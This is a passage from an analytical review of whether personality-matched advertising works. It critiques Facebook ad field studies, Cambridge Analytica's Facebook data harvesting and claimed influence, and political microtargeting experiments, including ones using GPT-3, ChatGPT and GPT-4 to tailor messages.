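Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) made the main methodological criticism in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, a letter to the journal that had published the campaign results. They argued that the campaigns did not randomly assign people to ads, so something other than the match between ad and personality may have caused the differences. Facebook's delivery optimisation is the obvious candidate.

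In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that optimisation can threaten the validity of field studies, but considered it highly unlikely to explain their pattern of results. Their original paper had already partly addressed the problem. In the beauty and crossword campaigns, both audiences saw both kinds of ad, so a better ad or a keener audience could not by itself produce a matching effect. The effects also remained when the team controlled for age and, in the crossword campaign, gender.

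This deals with the simplest alternative explanations but not with optimisation, because Facebook could have chosen different viewers in each of the four combinations. Suppose the wording of the beauty ads made no difference and a small group of keen online shoppers made every purchase. If this group made up 5% of the people who saw the mismatched ads and 7.7% of those who saw the matched ads, the matched ads would appear to sell 1.54 times as much.

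A shift from 5% to 7.7% is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Burtch and colleagues often found differences of more than a fifth of a standard deviation between the audiences of competing ads. Even the near-doubling among introverts would need a difference of just under a fifth. Purchases were so rare that a modest imbalance in who saw the ads could explain the whole result.

However, optimisation would also have had to favour the matched ads in both audiences, which would happen about one time in four if it worked in arbitrary directions. Optimisation could also have hidden part of a real effect. When Facebook showed an extravert ad to the introverted audience, it may have looked for the most outgoing people in it, who would have been the most likely to respond. The mismatched ads would then have reached people they suited fairly well, narrowing the gap between matched and mismatched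 ads.

An experiment in Detroit shows how easily this kind of sorting happens. In summer 2018, Braun and Schwartz helped the city test 14 Facebook ads, 12 of them for city jobs. They varied the psychological appeal as well as the job. Some ads invited people to serve their community and others to advance their career, and some were more emotional while others were more rational. The campaign targeted everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall and reached 96,150 people in three weeks.

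The audience for the domestic violence officer ads was 52.2% female, compared with 47.4% for the patrol officer ads. The emotional ads reached a slightly higher share of women than the rational ones (50.3% against 49.2%). These differences are small, but gender was one of the few characteristics that Braun and Schwartz could check. Facebook chooses viewers mostly by information it doesn't report, so controlling for age can't rule out optimisation in the beauty campaign.

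The crossword campaign has more visible problems. Its four combinations of ad and audience reached between 8,926 and 29,277 people each. Based on installs multiplied by cost per install, the team spent about $100 showing the high-openness ad to the low-openness audience and about $320 showing it to the high-openness audience. The campaign also ran on three networks. Burtch and colleagues warn that letting Meta decide where each ad appears is a clear way to end up with unbalanced audiences, since Instagram and Facebook users differ. They blame this setting for the uneven audiences in other researchers' earlier attempt at a fair comparison. They found no imbalance in their own test, which used identical settings for every ad and showed the ads only in the Facebook news feed.

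Adding a control group that sees no ad doesn't solve the problem either, because it shows how much each ad achieved among the people who saw it, and those people still differ from one ad to the next. Braun and Schwartz used such a control group in Detroit, and their audiences were still uneven. They think platforms are unlikely to offer a test that keeps the mix of viewers the same for each ad, because it would make the ads less profitable while the test ran.

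Many other published findings have the same weakness, according to a UBC Sauder School of Business review of studies that relied on platforms' own ad tests.

So the beauty and crossword campaigns show that the combination of ad, audience and Facebook's delivery system did better when the ad matched the audience, but not how much of the improvement came from the wording. This matters less to a retailer, who would use the same delivery system next time and might well get a similar result, but it means the campaigns don't prove that personality-matched words change behaviour.

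### Does the gain pay for itself?

Byron Sharp, Nick Danenberg and Steven Bellman, marketing researchers linked to the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute at the University of South Australia, wrote a second critical letter in 2018, raising mostly practical objections. According to the institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal*, they stressed that response rates in the beauty campaign were low overall and that extravert ads shown to introverts had the highest click-through rate.

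That is correct but not very damaging. Those women were the most likely to click and the least likely to buy, which shows that clicks are a poor measure of success. Sharp also told the University of South Australia (2018) that the effects of psychological targeting on anything beyond clicks were "ill defined". That seems unfair, because the study counted purchases and installs.

Sharp's argument about cost is stronger. Customised advertising is worth buying only if the extra response is worth more than the extra work, and Sharp saw no evidence that it was. The beauty campaign allows a rough check. Based on the return on investment that Matz and colleagues report for each combination, the matched ads earned about £7,900 in profit and the mismatched ads about £5,000, on about £1,900 of advertising each. Showing both audiences the introvert ads would have earned about £6,700 for nearly the same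 money.

On these figures, matching was worth about £1,200 more than using the better set of ads for everyone. That would have to cover a second set of five professionally designed ads and the analysis of the Likes. A campaign of this size might not have broken even, especially as the difference behind the £1,200 could be due to chance. Matching is more likely to be profitable for a large advertiser, because designing an ad costs the same whether it reaches one million people or a hundred million.

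Personality targeting also limits reach. The beauty campaign included only women associated with a handful of unusually extraverted or introverted Likes, so most potential customers would never have seen it. Narrow audiences also tend to be expensive. Many of Ahmadi and colleagues' Spotify audiences would need to double their click-through rates to pay off, and none of the three Facebook campaigns produced an average gain that large.

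An advertiser can avoid this by showing each person one of the two ads, but matching probably matters least for people in the middle of the scale, whom the campaigns mostly left out.

### Pooling the studies

*The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) combined 41 studies from marketing, psychology and computer science, some measuring how well digital footprints predict personality and others how well personality-tailored messages work. Footprints predicted only about 5% of the variation in personality, a correlation of about 0.22. A correlation of that size would put about 57% of people in the correct half for a trait, and it is well below the average of 0.35 in the earlier meta-analysis of social-media data.

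They also found that tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. Once they controlled for flaws in how studies were designed and evaluated, the combined effect of predicting personality and then tailoring the message was close to zero.

A "negligible" average effect doesn't rule out a gain that would interest a company with millions of viewers, because standard measures of effect size make rare events such as purchases look unimportant. The beauty campaign's result is a correlation of only about r = 0.002, since nearly everyone bought nothing whichever ad they saw, yet matched ads sold about 50% more than mismatched ones. The finding about design flaws is harder to dismiss, because it implies that more careful studies find smaller effects.

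Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' average effect of r = .18 for observed behaviour seems to conflict with this, but their meta-analysis covers messages matched to people's goals, values and other motives, many of which are closer to the decision than a broad personality trait is. For example, someone's reasons for volunteering should predict their response to an appeal for volunteers better than their extraversion does.

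### A randomised test in a German online shop

A company can avoid Facebook's influence by testing messages on its own website, where it decides who sees what. *Treatment Targeting by Scaled Behavioral Measurement* (Bauer, Grunewald and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run with a major fashion retailer in autumn 2020. The researchers matched messages to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Loss aversion isn't a Big Five trait, but it is a psychological characteristic that they inferred from online data, so the study's method is close to the beauty campaign's.

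When a visitor arrived at the German version of the shop, a program randomly chose one of two banners advertising the same discount of up to 70%. One told visitors to secure the discount, and the other told them not to lose it. The shop used cookies to show returning visitors the banner they had seen before. The trial covered about 484,000 visits, split almost equally between the two banners.

On average, the banner about losing the discount did not detectably change how much visitors spent or whether they bought anything. Bauer and colleagues then asked whether it worked on people who were especially averse to losses.

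To find such people, they invited some visitors to a short survey and gave each a voucher for 15% off. Visitors could keep it or gamble it for an equal chance of a 5% voucher or a larger one, worth 20%, 25% or 30% depending on the version of the survey. Someone who refuses the gamble even when the prize is 30% probably dislikes losses a great deal. The team sorted 582 people into six ranked categories based on their answers.

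The team then trained a model to predict these categories from information that any website receives automatically, such as the visitor's browser, device, region, time of visit and the page they came from. The team applied the model to everyone else in the trial and excluded the survey participants from the targeting test.

The model classed 43% of visitors as loss-averse. The banner about losing the discount raised spending by about 4% in this group and lowered it by about 3% among the others. Neither change was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the difference between them was. Bauer and colleagues calculated that showing the banner only to visitors classed as loss-averse would have raised the shop's revenue by 1.6%.

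This figure is a true targeting gain, because the comparison is with showing everyone the standard banner, which did as well on average as the other one. It is much smaller than the beauty campaign's 54%, but the two aren't comparable, because the beauty campaign compared matched ads with mismatched ones. Measured that way, the German shop's difference in revenue is about 3%.

Bauer and colleagues give a confidence interval of 1.4% to 1.8%, which is far too narrow. They repeatedly drew random halves of the same data and measured the uncertainty in the average result, which shrinks as more halves are drawn. The uncertainty in the effect on loss-averse visitors suggests a range from slightly below zero to about 3.5%.

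The model may also have detected something other than loss aversion. Among visitors who saw the standard banner, those it classed as loss-averse spent about 15% more than the rest. One possible explanation is that it picked out people with expensive phones, who might both spend more and react differently to a warning about a discount. Because visitors were randomly assigned to banners, we can conclude that the banner affected the two groups differently, but not that loss aversion was the reason.

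The comparison with a causal forest, a method that uses trial data to learn directly which visitors respond to a message, gives some support to the psychological approach. The forest produced no significant gain, even when trained on half of the visits. The model based on a short survey of 582 people did better, perhaps because the survey identified which difference between people to look for. But the shop has not tested the rule on live traffic. Bauer and colleagues estimated the 1.6% afterwards, from visitors who had happened to see the banner that the rule would have chosen for them.

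## Did it sway elections, and do matched political messages persuade?

Political campaigns find it harder than shops to tell whether matched ads work, because ballots are secret. The best-known attempt to use such ads was by Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled American voters with Facebook data. Investigators established how it got the data, but not whether it changed any votes. In experiments, people rate political ads that suit their personality as slightly more persuasive, but the experiments didn't measure how people voted.

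### How Cambridge Analytica got its data

Cambridge Analytica, whose chief executive was Alexander Nix, was part of a British group of companies called SCL. One of the fullest accounts of what it did is Noah Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, a 2019 ruling by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. The firm was bankrupt and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the FTC accepted the facts in it as undisputed. British investigators working from seized computers and documents gave a similar account.

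In late 2013 or early 2014, the firm learned of the Cambridge research on predicting personality from Likes. It wanted to offer voter profiling to American campaigns, and it partnered with Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist who already had a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends as well as the users themselves. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop this, but it gave existing apps another year, which was part of why Kogan's app was useful. Kogan set up a company and signed a contract with SCL that June. He agreed to collect Facebook data on people in 11 states, estimate their personalities and match them to voter records.

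A survey company recruited Americans that summer and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and let the app read their Facebook profiles. Half initially refused to let the app do this. The team then added a promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information", but it collected each user's Facebook ID, which identifies the person's profile.

Kogan used these people's answers and Likes to train a model that could estimate personality from Likes alone. He then applied it to their friends, who hadn't answered any questions. He generally trusted a score only if the person had liked at least 10 pages.

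Roughly 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, and through them it collected data on 50 to 65 million friends. At least 30 million of these people were identifiable Americans. The firm and SCL paid just over $500,000 for the data, or about 2 cents for each identifiable American. Facebook estimates the worldwide total at up to 87 million people.

### What the firm claimed and what it had

SCL's marketing material advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2020), checked this in an investigation that covered 31 servers, 42 laptops and computers, and more than 300,000 documents. It found evidence of these datasets, among others, as of September 2015:

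| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | About 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | About 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook Likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Personality and similar scores | 10 | 30 million |

Even someone in all five datasets would have had only about 4,100 data points. The ICO didn't have a full list of the data, so it says only that the firm may have exaggerated. The personality scores covered about 13% of the 230 million people cited in the advertisement.

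The firm's methods were also ordinary. It mostly used free, widely available software libraries and tried different models to see which predicted best. The ICO found no sign of proprietary technology, and thought the models were probably much less accurate for new people than for the people whose data trained them. In internal messages, some staff doubted the predictions and worried about how the company publicly described its work.

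The firm matched Kogan's data to its own by name, date of birth and location. A voter's record could then include an address, voting history, likely party and predicted personality. The firm also predicted people's partisanship, partly from Likes for pages such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association", and used the results to find groups of similar people to advertise to. Even if its ads did change votes, personality may not have been the reason, because a campaign can guess someone's views on guns from a Like for the National Rifle Association without a personality score.

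### What is known about 2016

The ICO suspects that some of the data, or scores derived from it, played a part in the 2016 American presidential election. It could not tell whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data, but it did find evidence that the firm had applied similar models to data from the Republican National Committee. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed, and some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted, so the lack of evidence that a campaign used Kogan's data doesn't prove that none did.

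The evidence on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU is clearer. The data Kogan gave SCL was about American voters, so the ICO concluded that the firm could not have used it in the referendum. SCL did a little work for Leave.EU, one of the campaigns for leaving, but this involved membership data from the UK Independence Party. The official campaign, Vote Leave, hired AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had also built software for SCL. This connection may be why many people believe Cambridge Analytica worked for Vote Leave. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) repeats that claim.

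In Byline Times (2020), a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had questioned the ICO called the regulator's letter narrow. He complained, among other things, that it left out a Channel 4 News report about the Trump campaign's attempts to deter African Americans from voting.

Some evidence comes from other sponsors' ads of that kind, though these were targeted by race and place. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, recorded the Facebook ads that a large panel of Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election and checked official records to see who voted. Turnout was 65.9% among people who had seen ads discouraging them from voting, and 67.8% among similar people who had not. The sponsors were groups that had not reported their campaigning to the authorities, including a Russian organisation.

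The study was not randomised, and the gap was no longer statistically significant when the comparison group was people who had seen other political ads, or people who had seen none. The researchers equate the gap to about 4.7 million votes, but that is 1.86% of about 253 million people, so the figure assumes that practically every adult in the country saw the ads.

### What Cambridge Analytica's own figures show

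The firm measured the effect of some of its ads. Quartz describes leaked documents about the firm's work for Thom Tillis, who won a Senate seat in North Carolina. One ad, aimed at voters the firm had classed as neurotic, contrasted scenes of violent chaos with a boy waving an American flag. Afterwards, 34% of those voters who had seen the ad named national security as their most important issue, compared with 22% of a more general control group.

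This is weak evidence for three reasons. If the control group included people of all personalities, the neurotic voters may have been more worried about security before they saw the ad. People who name an issue as important also don't necessarily vote for the candidate who campaigns on it. And the documents contain results for only two of the five personality groups, neurotic and conscientious voters, so the other three may have shown no effect.

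Pruysers and Blais set out a better test in *Political Parties and Microtargeted Election Advertising*. They randomly assign the firm's real ads from a midterm election to more than 2,000 Americans and test whether people whose personality matches their ad respond more favourably. They also test whether personality psychologists can tell which trait each ad was aimed at.

### Misuse of data and influence on votes

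The misuse of data is well established, and regulators punished several of those involved. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty in its settlement with the FTC for misleading users about their control over their personal information, and the ICO fined it £500,000. Britain barred Nix from acting as a company director for seven years. SCL Elections, one of the group's companies, had to pay £18,000 for ignoring an ICO order.

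The app would have deceived the people who used it even if Kogan's scores had been pure noise and the ads had not worked. Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, said in 2018 that we may never know whether anyone was unknowingly influenced to vote a certain way, but that we do know people's privacy was compromised, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018).

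In December 2016 a Swiss magazine claimed that Cambridge Analytica had decisively changed the result of the American election, and Behavioral Scientist's *Weapons of Mass Persuasion* describes many similar headlines after the scandal broke in 2018. Other coverage was too favourable to the firm. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) presents a letter from the UK Information Commissioner's Office almost as an acquittal, although the same letter describes how the firm obtained and handled the Facebook data. *Big Five personality traits and voting*, a meta-analysis, more cautiously describes the firm's effect on the 2016 election as still debated.

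### Five ads for an invented candidate

Experiments can at least show whether matching a political message to personality could work. Krotzek (2019), in *Inside the Voter's Mind*, adapted Hirsh and colleagues' phone-advert experiment to politics. He wrote five Facebook-style posts for a fictional independent candidate for Congress in Oregon, one for each Big Five trait. For example, the extraversion post emphasised rewards and social attention, and the neuroticism post emphasised threats and uncertainty.

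Krotzek recruited 199 American adults through social media. They filled in a 20-item personality questionnaire, saw one of the five posts at random for up to 30 seconds, and rated the candidate. He defined the match as each participant's score, from 1 to 5, on the trait their post was written for.

Each extra point of match was associated with a rating 3.66 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 7.22), so someone at the top of the trait scale would rate the candidate about 15 points more warmly than someone at the bottom. But the match had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to ever vote for him, with each point adding 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 10 (−0.27 to 0.40).

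The confidence interval around the 15-point figure runs from almost nothing to 29 points. None of the five posts had a significant effect when Krotzek analysed it separately. He also didn't control for the traits themselves. Agreeable people may be warmer towards any candidate, which would look like an effect of matching among those who saw the agreeableness post. The study is too small to rule out a modest effect on votes. The confidence interval for that effect extends to a difference of 1.6 points out of 10 between the best and worst match.

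The participants were not typical voters either, as Democrats outnumbered Republicans 87 to 33. They were also judging a stranger with no party. Voters know much more about a real presidential candidate, so a single post should change their feelings less.

Krotzek used questionnaire scores, which campaigns rarely have. Zarouali and colleagues (2022), in *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting*, came closer to what a campaign would do by using an algorithm to infer participants' extraversion from their writing. They then showed each participant a political ad that either matched or didn't match the inferred trait, and repeated this in a second experiment with emotionally charged ads. People found the matched ads more persuasive than the mismatched ones, so errors in the inferred scores did not eliminate the effect. The study did not compare matched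 ads with one good ad shown to everyone.

### Real Facebook ads and their AI rewrites

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky ran four larger studies using the British political ads that the model trained on Reddit readers had scored for openness. In the first, 440 people in Britain rated how persuasive they found ten of the ads, then answered 12 questions about their own openness. The second repeated this with about 800 people.

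To measure the fit between a person and an ad, the team compared the two openness scores:

mismatch = | z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. If a person is one standard deviation above average in openness and the ad is one below, the mismatch is 2.

For the other two studies, the team asked GPT-3 and then ChatGPT to rewrite each ad once for people high in openness and once for people low in it. From each model's rewrites, they chose the ten pairs that differed most in openness score. Participants saw one randomly chosen version of each of the ten ads.

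| Ads | People | Change in rating (1 to 5) per standard deviation of mismatch | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook ads | 440 | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Real Facebook ads, repeated | About 800 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| GPT-3 rewrites | About 800 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| ChatGPT rewrites | About 800 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

A worse fit was associated with a lower rating every time, but the result for GPT-3 was just short of statistical significance (p = .057). GPT-3 also followed the instructions poorly. Its two kinds of rewrite differed in openness by only 0.07 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's.

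The effect was largest for the real ads, but those results are the hardest to interpret. The ten ads covered different subjects, and personality is related to political views. If the ads with high openness scores were mostly about causes that open people already support, open people would rate them highly whatever their style. This is less of a problem for the rewrites, because both versions start from the same ad, and the effect there was less than half as large.

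Even the rewritten ads didn't always keep the same message. *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine* (Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues) shows an ad that asked people to tell Boris Johnson, then the prime minister, that vaccines should be available everywhere. The high-openness version invited readers to "join the global movement" for access to vaccines. The low-openness version told them to get vaccinated, protect their families and "take the traditional approach". Because the second version is largely about getting vaccinated yourself rather than vaccinating the world, people may have been responding to a different request as well as a different style.

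The team registered three of the four studies in advance. They had planned to sort the ads into two classes but switched to the continuous mismatch score, and they report that the planned analyses gave broadly similar results.

### What "2,490 people" means

Simchon and colleagues call their effects rather small but argue that they could matter a great deal in large audiences, since a fraction of a percentage point often decides an election. They simulated 100,000 responses and counted a person as persuaded if the rating was above 3, the middle of the scale. Going from the median mismatch to a perfect match added 2,490 persuaded people, and going from the worst match to the best added 11,405.

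But these 2,490 people have gone from rating an ad at or below the middle of a scale to rating it above the middle. They haven't changed their vote, or even necessarily their opinion. A rise of only about 0.07 points in a typical person's rating would produce this shift in ratings.

The figure also assumes a perfect match for everyone, which would require an ad for every level of openness and exact knowledge of each person's score. Its baseline is roughly the mismatch that would result from pairing people and ads at random. If openness follows a bell curve among both people and ads, and the ads are otherwise equally good, sending everyone an ad of average openness would remove about 29% of that mismatch. Choosing ads with estimates that correlate 0.39 with people's openness, the average for social-media data, would remove about 35%. The gain from targeting over the average ad would therefore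 be about 140 people per 100,000, rather than 2,490.

### Is a persuasive ad one that changes votes?

Ratings are useful to researchers because they are cheap to collect and every participant provides one, whereas very few people click on an ad and nobody can observe a vote. Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions.

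A correlation of 0.41 is fairly large, but it could arise without any persuasion. Someone who already wants stricter climate laws will probably find an ad for them persuasive and also report a favourable attitude to them afterwards. To show that an ad changed minds, a study needs a comparison group that saw no ad, or at least a measure of people's earlier opinions. The four studies measured only how people rated the ads.

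Krotzek's results are another reason for caution, because matching seemed to affect how people felt about the candidate but not whether they expected to vote for him. People's ratings of an ad are even less direct evidence of how they will vote than their feelings about the candidate.

Researchers sometimes describe the effect more confidently than this evidence justifies. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, call the persuasive benefits of microtargeting "well-established". A more accurate summary is that several studies have found that people rate matched ads slightly higher.

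### How much does an ordinary political ad do?

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments over 29 weeks, testing 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. Each week, they randomly assigned people to see either campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked them about the candidates.

On average, an ad moved people's opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the sponsor wanted. It moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically different from zero. These were professional ads from a presidential campaign, and researchers surveyed people immediately after they watched.

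The 0.7-percentage-point effect of seeing an ad instead of not seeing one amounts to 700 people per 100,000. If the 2,490 were votes, matching an ad to someone's personality would have more than three times the effect of showing them the ad at all.

A more plausible assumption is that matching makes an ad 50% more effective, which is roughly how much it raised sales in the beauty campaign. Matching would then add 0.35 percentage points to vote intentions, or 350 people per 100,000. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2% of the vote, so an effect this small could in principle decide a close state. But every voter would have to see the ad, the other side would have to not match its own ads, and the effect would have to last until election day.

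Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field test of digital ads that people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found a very small effect on precinct-level Democratic vote share. They also cite a review by Kalla and Broockman, who found that in general elections, early persuasion had faded by election day and attempts close to the day reliably failed.

Targeting could still help if a small average effect hid large effects on some people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found little sign of this. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the closely fought states. The study didn't measure personality, so responses might still vary more between people with different traits. The evidence for uniform responses is slightly weaker than it first appeared. The team ran four tests of whether the ads' effects varied by more than chance,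 and they did in one, which covered opinions of the candidates within groups of voters. A later *Errata* note corrected the result of another test from p = 0.96 to p = 0.096, which is much closer to significance but doesn't change the overall conclusion.

Testing ads and showing everyone the best one may be easier than matching ads to people, because it doesn't require knowing anyone's personality. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 to test 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. Some ads persuaded people more than others, by small but meaningful amounts. Three of the eight researchers work for Swayable, the company whose platform the campaigns used, but they analysed its complete archive, so they could not have picked only the experiments that worked.

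## How much does it add over coarser targeting or one good message?

A shop or campaign that already has one good message has alternatives to using personality data. It could use a weather forecast to decide when to send the message, or test several messages and send everyone the best one. In field experiments, the same offer has sold up to twice as well in some situations as in others. Experiments on tailoring political messages to individuals have had mixed results, and using more facts about each person has usually added little.

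### Sunshine, crowded trains and a rival's shop

In *Sunny, Rainy, and Cloudy with a Chance of Mobile Promotion Effectiveness*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2017) studied text and app promotions for a video-streaming service and an e-book service, sent to the mobile phones of more than six million people in China. They also tracked daily and hourly weather in 344 cities. According to *Sunny, rainy, or cloudy* (2017), a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, the response in sunny weather was about 1.2 times as high as in cloudy weather and 73% faster. In rain, it was about 0.9 times as high as in cloudy weather and 59% slower.

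Nobody can assign weather at random, so the team controlled for factors including location, time of day, temperature and humidity. They also ruled out differences in how people use their phones in the rain as an explanation. But some people who responded quickly on a sunny day might have bought later anyway, in which case the companies gained less than the 1.2 figure suggests.

The team also compared a neutral message with a "prevention" message, which stresses avoiding a loss. The prevention message weakened the benefit of sunshine but softened the drop in rain, so Li recommends neutral wording on sunny days and prevention wording on rainy ones. One of the researchers told PhillyVoice that rain puts people in a more negative mood, which suits a more negative message. A sender needs two messages and a forecast to follow this advice, and everyone in the same city gets the same text.

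Andrews, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Mobile Ad Effectiveness*, found a larger effect on subway trains. A phone company sent offers to 14,972 randomly chosen passengers and estimated how crowded each train was from the number of active phones on it. About 2.1% bought when there were fewer than two passengers per square metre, and 4.3% when there were five, or roughly one extra sale for every 45 offers.

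Rush-hour passengers might be keener buyers than midday travellers, so the team controlled for peak hours, weekends and phone use, and also looked at trains that filled suddenly because of delays or street closures. The effect remained. Their follow-up surveys suggest that people in a packed carriage turn to their phones to escape the crowd, and so become more open to offers. Ghose, Andrews and colleagues add in *Commuters in Crowded Subway Trains Are More Likely to Respond* that situations such as crowding can predict response better than demographics or past behaviour, but they don't compare such situations with personality.

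The beauty retailer had to show a matched ad to about 19,000 women to gain one extra customer, roughly 400 times as many people as with crowding. This ratio doesn't show how much more useful crowding is than personality, because a text message with an offer probably sells more than a cosmetics ad in a Facebook feed, whoever sees it. The relative increases are closer, at about 2 times for crowding and 1.54 times for personality. But they measure different things, because Andrews and colleagues compared offers in two situations, while Matz and colleagues compared two kinds of ad within the same audiences.

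Shops can also target offers by location. Fong, Fang and Luo (2015), in *Geo-Conquesting*, ran a randomised experiment with mobile discounts in three similar shopping areas, one near the shop, one near a competitor and one used as a benchmark. Deeper discounts brought increasing returns near the competitor but diminishing returns near the shop, partly because the shop was giving discounts to people who would have bought anyway.

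Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people near the shop would pay the full price of £10, and a half-price offer brings in 8 more. The shop's takings fall from £100 to £90. If the same offer attracts 8 people near the competitor who would not otherwise have come, the shop takes an extra £40.

Competitors can use targeting too. In *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons*, Dubé, Fang and colleagues (2017) used mobile coupons to randomly vary the prices of two rival cinemas at the same time. Either cinema could raise its profits by targeting people near the other, but if both do it, each is partly paying to win back its own customers.

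Phones can also record people's movements, which are more personal than a single location. *Mobile Targeting Using Customer Trajectory Patterns*, from the Marketing Science Institute, describes a 14-day experiment in a large shopping mall in June 2014, with 83,370 responses. Anindya Ghose, Beibei Li and Siyuan Liu chose offers according to each shopper's path through the mall. Shoppers were more likely to redeem these offers than those chosen by the other methods in the trial, and they redeemed them sooner and spent more.

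So individual data can improve on coarser targeting, but the data here covered what shoppers were doing that day rather than what sort of people they were. The method also worked less well at weekends and for people who like to browse, and the researchers warn that closely targeted offers can reduce impulse buying.

### Choosing the best ad for each group

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin, David Rand and three colleagues, directly tests targeting against one good message. The team ran the study in 2022 with American volunteers. It covered two policies, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, which is an immigration bill, and universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody.

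MIT News reports that in the first of two phases, more than 23,000 people either received only basic information about a policy or watched one video ad about it. Druckman reports that the team tested 26 messages, some appealing to values and others to expert opinion. The team used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict which message would work best for people with a given set of characteristics, such as age, party and moral values.

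In the second phase, the team randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to a control group or to one of three messages: the one that had done best overall, one picked at random, or the one the model chose for that person. Across the two policies, the model's choice was about 70% more persuasive than the best single message and about three times as persuasive as the random one. If a random message moved people 1 point, the best single message would move them about 1.8 points and the targeted one about 3.

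This is a large gain from targeting, but the team got it by using just one characteristic, such as party. Using more, up to four, added nothing. American campaigns can often get a voter's likely party from their voter files, so they could achieve all of this gain without estimating anyone's personality.

The gain also varied substantially between the two policies, so a campaign on a different issue should not expect a 70% gain. In another experiment, the team used ads that covered several issues at once and chose them by people's characteristics, such as political knowledge, race and education. Targeting did no better than the best single message.

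The model learned directly from people's responses, without a theory of personality. Harukawa (2021) contrasts this kind of method with the psychometric approach, which starts from a theory about which ads suit which psychological types and fails if the theory is wrong. Learning from responses avoids that risk but needs a lot of data, which may be why the causal forest in the German fashion shop produced no significant gain.

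Tappin has since used hundreds of experiments on real American campaign ads to simulate what targeting could achieve in practice. Tappin concludes in a talk abstract, *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting* (2024), that the effect is likely to be small, and perhaps negligible given how campaigns currently work.

LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) reports that even very finely targeted climate messages were not uniquely persuasive, although climate policy should suit tailoring because different groups prefer different policies.

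### GPT-4 against its own generic message

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a new message for each person, whereas Tappin's team chose among finished ads. The 8,587 American participants first reported ten things about themselves, including age, occupation, location, religion and party, and were then randomly assigned to one of four groups.

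About 64% of participants read a message of around 200 words that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of their true characteristics. Another 10% read one tailored to false characteristics, and 16% read a generic message from GPT-4, which knew nothing about them. The other 10% read nothing. The messages argued for one of four positions, and everyone then rated their support for that position. The table shows how many percentage points higher support was than among people who read nothing:

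| Issue | Tailored to true characteristics | Tailored to false characteristics | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the tailored and generic messages did not differ significantly. On China and NATO, the generic message was significantly better. None of the renewable-energy messages had a detectable effect, perhaps because most people already agreed with them.

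The NATO results also show why the choice of comparison matters. Messages tailored to true characteristics did nearly six times as well as those tailored to false ones, but the generic message did better than both. If the study had compared only the two tailored groups, tailoring would have appeared to work.

Each additional characteristic added about 0.13 points, which was not statistically different from zero. At that rate, going from one characteristic to nine would add about 1 point, and possibly nothing. No characteristic was significantly more useful than any other. People aged 46 or over responded more to the tailored messages than younger people did, but the researchers tested several subgroups, so this difference could be due to chance.

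Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for these positions may have depended little on who was reading them. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the idea that it misjudged people. When asked to predict people's positions on issues such as abortion from their demographics and other information about them, GPT-4 was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing and 39% for human workers. A conventional model trained on other people's answers reached 58%, so the information allowed better predictions than GPT-4 made.

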